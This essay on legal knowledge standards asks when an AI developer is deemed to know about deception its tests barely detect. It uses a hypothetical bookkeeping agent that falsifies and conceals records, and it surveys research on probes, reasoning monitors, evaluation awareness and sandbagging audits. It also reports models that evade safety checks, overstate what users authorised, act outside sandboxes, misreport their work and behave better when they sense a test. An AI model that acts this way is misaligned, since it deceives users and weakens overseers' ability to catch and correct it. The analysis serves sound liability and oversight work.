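# What an AI developer should be deemed to know about deception its tests can barely detect

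## What does it mean to be deemed to know something?

Many legal rules depend on what a person knew. A seller who misdescribes a painting commits fraud only if she knows the description is false, and the time limit for a lawsuit may start on the day the injured person learns of the injury. But knowledge is hard to prove, and people sometimes have reasons to avoid it. Courts and legislatures have therefore made rules under which they treat a party as knowing a fact whether or not the party was ever aware of it. That party is "deemed" to know the fact.

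These rules matter to the companies that develop AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots and software agents. Models sometimes mislead the people who use or test them, and only some of this deception is caught by developers' checks. These include red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour to find it before others do), examining a model's internal computations, and monitoring after release. Suppose a deception gets past all of these checks and a customer loses money. The developer's staff may truthfully say that they did not know. How much that helps them depends on the kind of knowledge the rule requires.

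### From knowledge to negligence

Actual knowledge means awareness of a fact. The US Supreme Court read the phrase literally in *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020). Christopher Sulyma worked at Intel from 2010 to 2012, and his retirement plans put part of his money into hedge funds and private equity. The plans' administrators e-mailed him directions to a website that disclosed this, and their records showed that he visited the site repeatedly. He testified that he did not remember reviewing the disclosures. When he sued in 2015, the administrators argued that he was too late, because federal pension law allowed only three years from the date he had "actual knowledge" of the alleged breach. The justices unanimously rejected that argument, holding that a person who is unaware of a fact does not actually know it, "however close at hand the fact might be".

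Several states of mind rank below actual knowledge. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a 2023 case about criminal threats, the US Supreme Court majority ranked purpose (wanting the result) highest, followed by knowledge, recklessness and negligence. That ranking omits willful blindness, which the Court had placed just below actual knowledge and above recklessness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* in 2011. The Vermont Legislature's *Willful Blindness* (2024) reproduces the passage from *Global-Tech*.

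| State | What the driver has in mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | She is aware of the fact | Her mechanic has shown her the broken brake line, and she drives off |
| Willful blindness | She believes the fact highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it | She is nearly sure the brakes have gone, and cancels the inspection so that nobody can tell her |
| Recklessness | She consciously disregards a substantial and unjustified risk | She has felt the pedal going soft, thinks the brakes might fail, and takes the mountain road anyway |
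| Negligence | She has no thought of the risk, but a reasonably careful driver would have | She has skipped brake checks for six years and never considers the matter |

Negligence is the only level that does not depend on what the driver was thinking. It compares her with a reasonably careful person. Some drivers are not even negligent, such as one whose brakes fail the day after a competent service because of a crack that no garage could have seen.

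The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal laws, ranks these mental states. Proof of a higher state also satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a prosecutor who proves knowledge has also proved recklessness. If an offence specifies no mental state, the code requires at least recklessness. To be negligent under the code, a defendant must have fallen grossly short of reasonable care, while in an ordinary civil lawsuit falling short is generally enough.

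### Constructive and imputed knowledge

Constructive knowledge is the "should have known" standard. Winston & Strawn's *Defining Knowledge in a Purchase Agreement* quotes *Black's Law Dictionary*, which defines it as knowledge "that one using reasonable care or diligence should have" and that the law therefore attributes to the person. Inquiry notice is a similar standard. It applies when a party has facts that would lead a reasonable person to investigate, and courts then treat the party as knowing whatever the investigation would have shown. Sulyma would have had a much harder case if the pension statute had used either standard.

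Imputed knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to one person because someone else has it. *When Is a Principal Charged With an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) gives the example of Isabella, an art collector who employs Bernard to sell her paintings. Bernard sells one to Junius as a Vermeer, knowing that it is a nineteenth-century forgery. Isabella honestly believes it is genuine. If a court imputes Bernard's knowledge to her, she is liable for fraud alongside him. DeMott calls this a legal fiction, though a fairly harmless one, since nobody supposes that Isabella really knew. Imputation assigns responsibility, and companies could hardly do business without something like it, because a company can know things only through people.

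Judges sometimes mix the two terms. In *Sulyma*, the US Supreme Court wrote that the law will sometimes "impute" constructive knowledge. But constructive and imputed knowledge are different ideas, and they can combine. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, imputes to an employer facts that an agent "knows or has reason to know" if they are material to the agent's duties. So a company may have to answer for something that none of its employees knew but one of them should have known.

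### What turns on the answer

Claims for compensation usually require the least proof of knowledge. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that an injured person must show it is more likely than not that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the injury. Constructive knowledge of the danger is enough. Some claims require no knowledge. Junius could sue Isabella for breach of warranty, on the ground that Bernard's description formed part of the bargain, whatever either of them believed about the painting.

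Most American states allow punitive damages, which punish a defendant over and above the victim's loss, only for something worse than carelessness, such as malice or conscious disregard of other people's safety. Choi, however, lists them among the awards available in negligence cases. DeMott points out that Junius might obtain them for fraud but could not for breach of warranty.

Criminal guilt requires even more. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, most ordinary criminal statutes require that the defendant acted knowingly. Prosecutors can sometimes rely on recklessness, but juries have been reluctant to convict manufacturers on that basis. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors argued that Ford's executives knew of the design flaw and ignored it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. When a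 self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company operating the car and charged the distracted backup driver instead.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is the first American law of its kind, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers of the most advanced models. A developer can be penalized for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that honestly did not know its statement was false can therefore still be penalized if the statement was unreasonable.

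A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of "discovering" it. New York's RAISE Act instead gives a developer 72 hours from learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the passage reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. That deadline could pass while the company's engineers are still arguing about what the facts mean. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

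### Knowing for one purpose and not for another

The question "did the company know?" therefore often has no single answer, partly because legislatures choose different standards, sometimes within the same statute. Sulyma's three-year period to sue began when he had actual knowledge, but under other sections of the same pension law, the period begins when a plaintiff "acquired or should have acquired" that knowledge. An employee who never opens his mail could be treated as having knowledge under those sections even if he lacks it under Sulyma's.

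The rules on whose knowledge counts vary too. The Washington State Legislature's *Imputed knowledge and notice* removes imputation in real-estate brokerage, so a client is not deemed to know facts that only the client's agent knows, unless the two agree otherwise in writing. Businesses make similar arrangements by contract. Winston & Strawn describe company sale agreements that list the people whose knowledge will count as the seller's. Suppose a software firm sells a division under an agreement that names only the chief executive and the finance director, and a product-safety engineer knew of a serious defect but told neither of them. Under the contract, the firm may not have known about the defect. If the defect injures a customer, a court applying the ordinary agency rule could well find that the firm did know.

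### Deception and ordinary error

Model deception is behaviour that systematically causes false beliefs in users, testers or the developer in pursuit of some result. It does not require the model to be conscious or to have intentions in the human sense.

That pattern separates deception from ordinary error. A model that misreads an invoice for $1,080 as $1,800 has made a mistake. Over many invoices, such mistakes will tend to fall in both directions, and the model will do nothing in particular to hide them. But if wrong figures appear mainly when the accounts would not otherwise balance, always make them balance, and are left out of the model's summary, the errors serve a particular result and are concealed. A single record can look identical in both cases, so telling them apart may take many records or some evidence from inside the model.

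Two related behaviours make testing harder. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, for instance when a model that can carry out a dangerous task fails it under examination. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is probably being tested. This recognition is not deceptive in itself, but it weakens the evidence from a clean test because the model may behave differently in real work. Ordinary errors do not depend on whether a model is being tested, so a developer can estimate their rate by sampling, much as a factory samples light bulbs.

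### An invented case: the bookkeeping agent

In this hypothetical example, a developer releases an AI agent that does bookkeeping for businesses. One of its jobs is reconciliation, which means comparing a business's ledger with its bank statements and explaining any differences. In 1 of every 100,000 sessions, the agent falsifies the reconciliation record and hides what it did. Customers run 20 million sessions a month, so it does this in about 200 sessions a month. Before release, the developer ran 10,000 tests and found no falsification.

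### Kind, model and instance

Someone who says that this developer "knew its AI could deceive people" might mean that people in the field knew AI models can do this, that the developer knew this particular model was prone to it, or that the developer knew the agent had falsified a particular customer's record on a particular day. A more general claim can be true when a more specific one is false, but people arguing about AI liability often switch between them.

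A California case about dogs shows the difference between knowing of a general danger, knowing that particular animals are dangerous, and foreseeing a particular attack. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large Presa Canarios, which killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. Everybody knows that big dogs can be dangerous, and that alone would hardly have supported a murder charge. Nobody knew beforehand that the dogs would attack that neighbour on that day. The damaging evidence concerned these two dogs. According to Just Security, they had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents, and Knoller had been warned repeatedly and admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The trial judge ordered a new trial on that count, but the California Supreme Court later held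 that the charge required only that she was aware her conduct endangered another person's life, not that she foresaw the particular attack.

The legal consequences of knowing something depend on how specific the knowledge is. Fraud concerns knowledge of a particular instance, such as Bernard's knowledge that this painting was a forgery. Reporting duties concern incidents that have happened. A negligence claim can start from a general kind of danger because, as Choi writes, the precise manner of an injury is unimportant if the developer should have foreseen its general nature. The plaintiff must still prove that the developer took fewer precautions than reasonable care required.

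The easiest question about the bookkeeping agent is whether its developer knew that this kind of failure, deception by a model, could happen. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, lists a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert monitoring as a critical safety incident. That category is much narrower than falsified accounts, but once the law was enacted, a developer could not plausibly call deception by a model unheard of. It is harder to say whether the developer knew that *this* model was prone to falsify records. It had no actual knowledge, since 10,000 tests had turned up nothing, but whether it should have known remains open. Nobody at the company could have identified any of the 200 falsified records.

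Suppose the developer later learned the true rate. It still could not say which customers had false books, but it would be practically certain that next month's 20 million sessions would include some falsified records. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* defines knowledge of a result as practical certainty about it. The risk in any one session would still be tiny, so whether the developer "knew" could depend on whether a court looked at the single session or the whole month.

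## How much model deception can developers detect?

The developer of the hypothetical bookkeeping agent ran 10,000 tests before release and found no falsified records, but the agent then falsified about 200 a month. Whether the developer should have known depends first on what its tests could have shown. Developers look for deception by putting a model in staged situations, reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and measuring its internal computations. Researchers also run audits in which one team hides a flaw and another tries to find it. The results from 2025 and 2026 are uneven, and some of the best scores come from conditions a developer would rarely have.

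### What 10,000 clean tests can show

If the agent falsifies 1 session in 100,000, each session has a 0.99999 probability of being clean. The probability that 10,000 independent sessions are all clean is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.905. The developer therefore had about a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one falsified record.

A developer that does not know the rate can use 10,000 clean tests to estimate how high it could be. If the rate were 3 in 10,000 or higher, all 10,000 tests would be clean at most about 5% of the time. The developer can therefore put an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the rate with 95% confidence. (Dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately the same bound.) At that rate, 20 million sessions a month would produce 6,000 falsified records, 30 times the true number.

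| Tests run | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 behaviour at least once | Upper bound on the rate if nothing turns up | Falsified sessions a month at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 3 in 1,000 | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 3 in 10,000 | 6,000 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 3 in 100,000 | 600 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 200 |

For scale, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports alignment tests that produced tens of thousands of transcripts, spread over many kinds of misbehaviour. Creating 300,000 tests of a single behaviour would be hard if people had to write each one, but bookkeeping tests would be much easier because a script can generate the ledgers and bank statements.

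The table is based on two unsafe assumptions, that graders recognise every falsified record and that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in customers' sessions. If a grader catches only half of the falsified records, the number of tests needed doubles.

### Behavioural tests and red-teaming

A behavioural test puts the model in a situation where deception would be useful and records what it does. In red-teaming, people or other models keep varying the situation until something goes wrong. Neither method requires a theory of how the model works, and both find a good deal of deception. For instance, Anthropic's tests showed that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when the harm seemed low.

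These methods miss situations that nobody thought to stage. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit had thin coverage of very long tasks and settings with several AI agents. Its internal tests did not catch the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, or a milder case in which the model read files outside a test's sealed environment. An outside partner noticed the milder case, investigated, and found that an earlier model, Fable 5, had used the same exploit.

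Tests can also miss rare behaviour. When Anthropic monitored real use of its model inside the company, fewer than 0.01% of outputs showed the model working around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. If a behaviour occurred at exactly that rate, 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 tests would miss it more than a third of the time.

Even when a test provokes deception, the person reading the results may dismiss the evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offered tempting shortcuts. An automated grader marked some runs as cheating, but on a first skim peralice thought the grader was faulty because the model's account of its work was convincing. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, which anyone could have seen by comparing the account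 with the code.

### When the model recognises the test

Anthropic had encountered evaluation awareness by October 2025, when it decided not to report full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. The scenarios gave the model opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt murder and frame someone for financial crimes, and the model often remarked that they looked like tests. Anthropic explained that it did not trust the results to be "representative of behavior in the real extreme situations" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

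A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test in Claude Opus 4.6, and some kinds of misbehaviour then increased modestly, according to the blogger thezvi's discussion of the model's system card in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Because the researchers changed the signals directly, this is better evidence than a correlation that recognising a test affects behaviour. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs of a web-research test, the same model recognised the test and decrypted the answers.

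In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

Measured evaluation awareness rose again in November, with the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 that cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus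 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction, so nobody can tell how far to discount a clean result.

An experiment by peralice gives a rough estimate of how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. Fable 5.2, given a task with a tempting shortcut, took the shortcut in 34% of runs. That fell to 7% when peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, using a single contrived environment, and calls it very tentative. If recognising a test cut the bookkeeping agent's falsification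 rate to a fifth, the rate under test would be 1 in 500,000, and the chance of detecting any falsification in 10,000 tests would fall from 9.5% to about 2%.

If the agent recognised every test and never falsified a record in one, a million clean tests would provide no more evidence about customers' sessions than ten. The bound of 3 in 10,000 would still be correct for test sessions, but it would not apply to customers' sessions, because the developer would have sampled from the wrong population. If the agent recognised nine tests in ten, the developer's 10,000 tests would provide only as much evidence as 1,000 unrecognised tests, and the first row of the table would apply. The developer usually cannot tell which row applies to its own tests.

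Improvements in test results are ambiguous for the same reason. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models recognising the test.

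### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this reasoning for signs that the model is working on something other than what its output states.

In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute measured how well model deception can be detected. They trained 13 models to hide something. One model treated every user as a woman. When a user asked it to translate a sentence about buying a baguette into French, it used feminine endings and wrote in its reasoning that it did so because of the user's sex. When the user asked outright whether it thought she was male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny it, then answered that it had no information about her gender.

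A second model read the first model's reasoning and answers and judged which answers were lies. Its balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5, was 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. The second model did best of the four detectors in the study, but the researchers warn that the comparison favoured it. They kept only lies where the written reasoning showed that the model knew its answer was false, and these are the easiest lies to catch by reading the reasoning.

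Outside such an experiment, a model's reasoning may be incomplete or misleading. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could control what it wrote in its reasoning more reliably than almost any of the company's earlier models, and took this as weak evidence that the model would be harder to monitor. A developer that checks only a model's reasoning will miss any deception that doesn't appear there.

### Probes

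As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on activations from examples labelled honest or dishonest. The probe can then score new activations, even if the model's output contains no admission of dishonesty.

A 2025 probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for flagging an answer. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

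Their own study compared lies that models told on instruction with lies that training had instilled. They tested two probes and a classifier that asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspect answer and looks for a pattern in the replies that indicates lying. Across 31 models of very different sizes, these detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt had told the models to lie. Median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 on the prompted lies, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained ones. The researchers concluded that current detectors could not support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they might still be useful alongside other evidence.

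Detection had improved four months later. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the organisation FAR.AI labelled 163,016 transcripts according to whether the model had knowingly said something false, and trained larger probes on about 153,000 of them. They append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the answer themselves, first as "Yes" and then as "No", and compare the probe's scores for the two.

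They first tried the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to carry out a second one. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad example a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50%. The best probes reached 98.7% and 98.0% on two collections of tasks. The strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions scored 97.7% and 97.6%, so the probes' lead was small on this measure, although they cost far less to run. The lead was wider at the strict settings that a developer might use. With the threshold at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a text monitor. The researchers set that threshold on the same data they were scoring, which tends to overstate a detector's performance.

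The more relevant test involved eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the June study. Two models can deny the same goal in the same words, one truthfully and one falsely, so nobody can tell from the text which one is lying. The probes scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight. A much simpler measure, how strongly the model leaned towards admitting rather than denying, had a similar median score. Part of the difference from June comes from the choice of metric, because the June probes also scored better on AUROC, at 0.75, than on balanced accuracy. But the new probes also detected much that the earlier ones had missed.

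Their most revealing failure came from a model that the researchers had trained to steer business customers towards renting computer chips from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free users it behaved normally. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials when a business customer asked about the hidden goal, but only 2% when a free user asked. Its false-positive rate was 2%, so the second result was no better than flagging answers at random. The researchers suggest that in the free-user setting the model may not, in any useful sense, "believe" that it has the goal. An auditor who tested the model only through a free account would have found very little, even with a good probe.

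False alarms are the other difficulty. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a challenge in realistic use, and the problem is worse when the behaviour is rare. If the probe's 94% detection rate and 2% false-positive rate carried over to the bookkeeping agent, in a month it would flag 188 of the 200 falsified sessions and about 400,000 honest ones, so about one flag in 2,100 would be genuine. For half of the flags to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to be around 1 in 100,000. Scoring every step of a session separately adds to the problem. At a 1% false-positive rate per step, and with independent errors, an honest session of 50 steps would have roughly a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

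A probe can still serve as a fast first filter, followed by a slower reviewer. Anthropic used a similar two-stage search, though without probes, to look for cases in which its models had reached outside computer systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first pass over about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, after which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts (about 2%). A company with capable AI reviewers may therefore be able to handle hundreds of thousands of flags a month. But the reviewer needs some way to settle each case, and there is no evidence for a hidden goal comparable to the bank statement that can settle whether a record is false.

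### Audits with a known answer

In an ordinary audit, nobody knows what the auditors have missed. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, avoided this problem by planting the flaws. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had harmless oddities, such as switching languages. A second team had to work out which models were sandbaggers.

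In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes. They classified one model correctly, missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly labeled all three normal models as sandbaggers. A probe correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but probes also raised false alarms, and the team had trouble deciding when to trust them.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and was allowed to train the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored the sandbaggers to full performance and exposed the one the team had missed. But it sometimes improved the normal models too, so improvement alone did not prove sandbagging. The team's final score was two out of five, which it could have matched by labeling every model a sandbagger.

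The exercise involved one team of investigators and ten models, including five from an easier practice round, so it cannot establish a general detection rate. The sandbagging was also put there deliberately by people trying to win. Deception that arises by accident in training might be easier to find, especially if the model writes about it in its reasoning, or harder if the model adapts to the investigation. Training removed the sandbagging more reliably than the team could identify it, so a developer might fix such a flaw without ever learning it existed.

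### Three meanings of "undetectable"

People call deception undetectable when no method could have found it, when the methods in use missed it, or when it became obvious only after someone knew what to look for. Most of the evidence concerns deception that particular methods missed.

None of these studies shows deception that no method could find, and experiments of this kind could hardly show it. To test a lie detector, researchers need examples that they know to be lies. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because establishing that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers therefore could not knowingly include a lie that left no trace in any setting. Such lies may exist, but a developer claiming that its model told one would need more than a list of checks that found nothing, because a different method might have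 detected the lie. In the FIBS study, identical denials were impossible to tell apart from the text, but a probe separated them almost perfectly.

By contrast, in many cases one method has caught deception or other misbehaviour that another missed. The October probes detected false denials that the June probes had missed. Taylor's investigators found the sandbagging model they had previously missed once they could train the models. A developer may also miss misbehaviour that its existing methods could detect, because it hasn't searched all the relevant transcripts. Before its search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 and identified three incidents. That scan left out a set of transcripts in which the model also turned out to have internet access, and which contained a fourth incident. The company came across the set while assembling records for an outside evaluator.

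Checks that succeed in published studies often depend on the researchers already knowing the answer. Taylor and colleagues tried further techniques on the same models after their game ended, and some looked promising. They caution that this is not strong evidence that the investigators could have won with those techniques, because the investigators had limited time and did not know which models were deceptive. In the FIBS study, probes scored 63% on a model that had learned to underperform in mathematics and deny it, and 93% once the researchers showed the model an example of the hidden behaviour. In one collection of agent tasks, the researchers also had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task", because vaguer questions produced too many false alarms. A developer that did not yet suspect a side task would have had less reason to choose that question.

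The developer's tests missed the bookkeeping agent's falsifications, but another method could have found them. Without examining the model, a program could recompute each reconciliation from the ledger and the bank statement and compare the result with the agent's record. The 10,000 tests failed because the behaviour was rare, and perhaps because the agent recognised that it was being tested. Checking 300,000 real sessions after release, 1.5% of one month's total, would give a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified record, and the sessions would not be staged tests that the agent might recognise. The Bird Labs model would be much harder to catch this way, because its advice to a business customer might be sensible on any given day and no external record would show its reasons for giving that advice.

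## What would a reasonably careful developer have found out?

A program that recomputed each reconciliation would have exposed the bookkeeping agent, but its developer never ran one. The developer should have known about the falsified records if a reasonably careful company in its position would have run that program or something like it. Careful conduct includes finding things out, so negligence is partly a rule about knowledge, even though lawyers usually describe it as a rule about conduct. The driver who skipped brake checks for six years, for example, was careless because of what a check would have revealed. With AI models, it is hard to decide which checks to expect of a developer.

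### The duty to inquire

Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 until 1969, when lung disease disabled him. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. He sued eleven manufacturers and died before the trial. A jury found against the six that remained in the case. A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), which sets out what a manufacturer has to find out about its own product.

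The judges held each manufacturer to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". An expert keeps up with the science, so the law presumes that the manufacturer knows the published research, whether or not anyone at the company has read it. The manufacturer must also test its product, and the more dangerous the product might be, the more research it must do. It cannot wait for someone else to report a danger. None of the asbestos companies had ever tested how their insulation affected the workers who used it.

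The verdict rested on strict liability, which normally requires no proof of carelessness. But Borel's complaint was that nobody had warned him, and the Fifth Circuit explained that a seller must warn only of dangers that reasonable care would have revealed, which is the same test as in negligence. The jury separately found four of the six companies negligent, though none grossly so.

The bookkeeping developer's 10,000 clean tests closely resemble one piece of evidence in the case, a 1945 survey of insulation workers in navy shipyards that found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease generally takes ten to twenty-five years or longer to appear. When other researchers examined 1,522 insulation workers for a study published in 1965, they found signs of asbestosis in almost half, and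 in more than 90% of those with over forty years' experience. The 1945 figures may have been accurate, but they were little guide to the risk over a full working life. An expert should have noticed that, and should also notice that 10,000 clean tests are weak evidence about a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions.

The expert standard can also help a developer, because the literature shows which checks do not work. But what an expert should know depends on the release date. A developer that released an agent in July 2026 could cite the poor results that Cooney and colleagues had reported in June as a reason for not relying on probes. One that released an agent in November would also have had to take account of the much better results from Hollinsworth and colleagues.

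### When most of the industry skips the check

In 1928 two tugs towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast met a gale, and the barges sank. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed the storm warnings. Most tugs at the time had no receivers either, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) the Second Circuit refused to accept that custom as an excuse. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) traces the result to a comparison of costs, since a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without one.

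Suppose three laboratories examine their models' internal computations for signs of deception before release, and every other developer relies on behavioural tests. Under Hand's rule, the others cannot defend themselves by showing that most developers do the same. *Borel* weakens their position further, because an expert would have read what the three laboratories published. The three laboratories' practice would also be evidence that the check is feasible.

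It would not prove that the check is required. Hand wrote of devices that were available as well as new, and a tug owner could buy a finished radio receiver and install it. Interpretability checks are less settled. A developer can read its own model's activations, but it needs labelled examples and skilled staff, and it has to know what to do with an ambiguous result. Choi similarly argues that a developer cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique or excuse itself because its industry lags, but that reasonable care does not extend to cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. A probe that had caught real deception at several companies would be hard to describe as cutting-edge research, though one that had succeeded only on models built for an experiment still could be.

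Choi also considers a more lenient standard, borrowed from medicine. Doctors often disagree about the best treatment, and courts generally accept a treatment that follows an established custom, even if only a minority of doctors follow it. If courts treated AI developers the same way, a company that relied on behavioural tests would be safe as long as a recognised group of developers did likewise. Choi thinks this arguably suits a field whose methods are still changing quickly, and it would still rule out practices that are obviously unacceptable. But only a handful of companies would set the custom, and each of them saves money by testing less, which is the situation Hand's rule is meant for. The choice between the two standards could decide a case about probes. It would matter less for the bookkeeping agent, because checking a ledger against a bank statement is ordinary accounting, and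 no school of developers is likely to argue against it.

Written standards could eventually narrow the argument over what a reasonably careful developer would have found out. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, courts generally treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, while compliance with regulations usually does not guarantee a defence. Kierans and colleagues expect the voluntary risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, to acquire legal force in this way. But the framework would give a jury little help on deception because, as Choi points out, by its own account there is no consensus on reliable methods of measurement.

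### What a precaution is worth

Hand turned his comparison of costs into a formula in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose and sunk in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. Under Hand's formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L.

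The bookkeeping agent falsifies about 200 records a month, or 2,400 a year. If each one costs a customer $5,000, a monitoring check that prevented half of them would stop 1,200 falsifications and save customers $6 million a year. If the check cost $2 million a year, the savings would be three times the cost, so leaving it out looks negligent.

But that calculation assumes that the agent falsifies records, which the developer did not know. If the agent had no such flaw, the check would prevent nothing. The fair comparison multiplies the $6 million by the probability a careful developer would have assigned to the flaw before anyone knew of it.

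| Chance that the model has the flaw | Expected yearly saving | Is it negligent to omit the $2 million check? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.6 million | No |
| 33% | $2 million | Break-even |
| 50% | $3 million | Yes |
| 100% | $6 million | Yes |

If the two sides agree about the costs, the case depends on that probability. The customer's expert might put it at 40% and the developer's at 10%, and both would be using the formula correctly. Larger losses lower the break-even point. If each falsified record cost $50,000, the check would save $60 million and the break-even point would fall to about 3%.

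The developer in the 10% row may still be at fault, because it could have investigated before deciding whether to buy the full check. Suppose it could recompute 300,000 real sessions for $50,000, with a 95% chance of exposing the flaw if it exists. If the flaw turned up, the developer could pay $2 million for the full check and prevent $6 million of losses, a net gain of $4 million. At a 10% chance of the flaw, the recomputation is worth 10% of 95% of $4 million, or $380,000, far more than it costs. It would be worth doing at any probability above about 1.3%. A developer may therefore have a duty to investigate a suspicion that is much too weak to justify an expensive remedy.

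Real cases are rarely this simple. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reproduces California's standard jury instruction, which contains no formula and tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Judges also resist relying on arithmetic alone when the harm is grave. *Borel* relies on an earlier case about a polio vaccine that gave the disease to roughly one person in a million. The manufacturer called that risk too small to mention, and the court disagreed. The bookkeeping agent's failure is ten times as frequent, although losing money is far less serious than paralysis.

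### What a clean test result is worth

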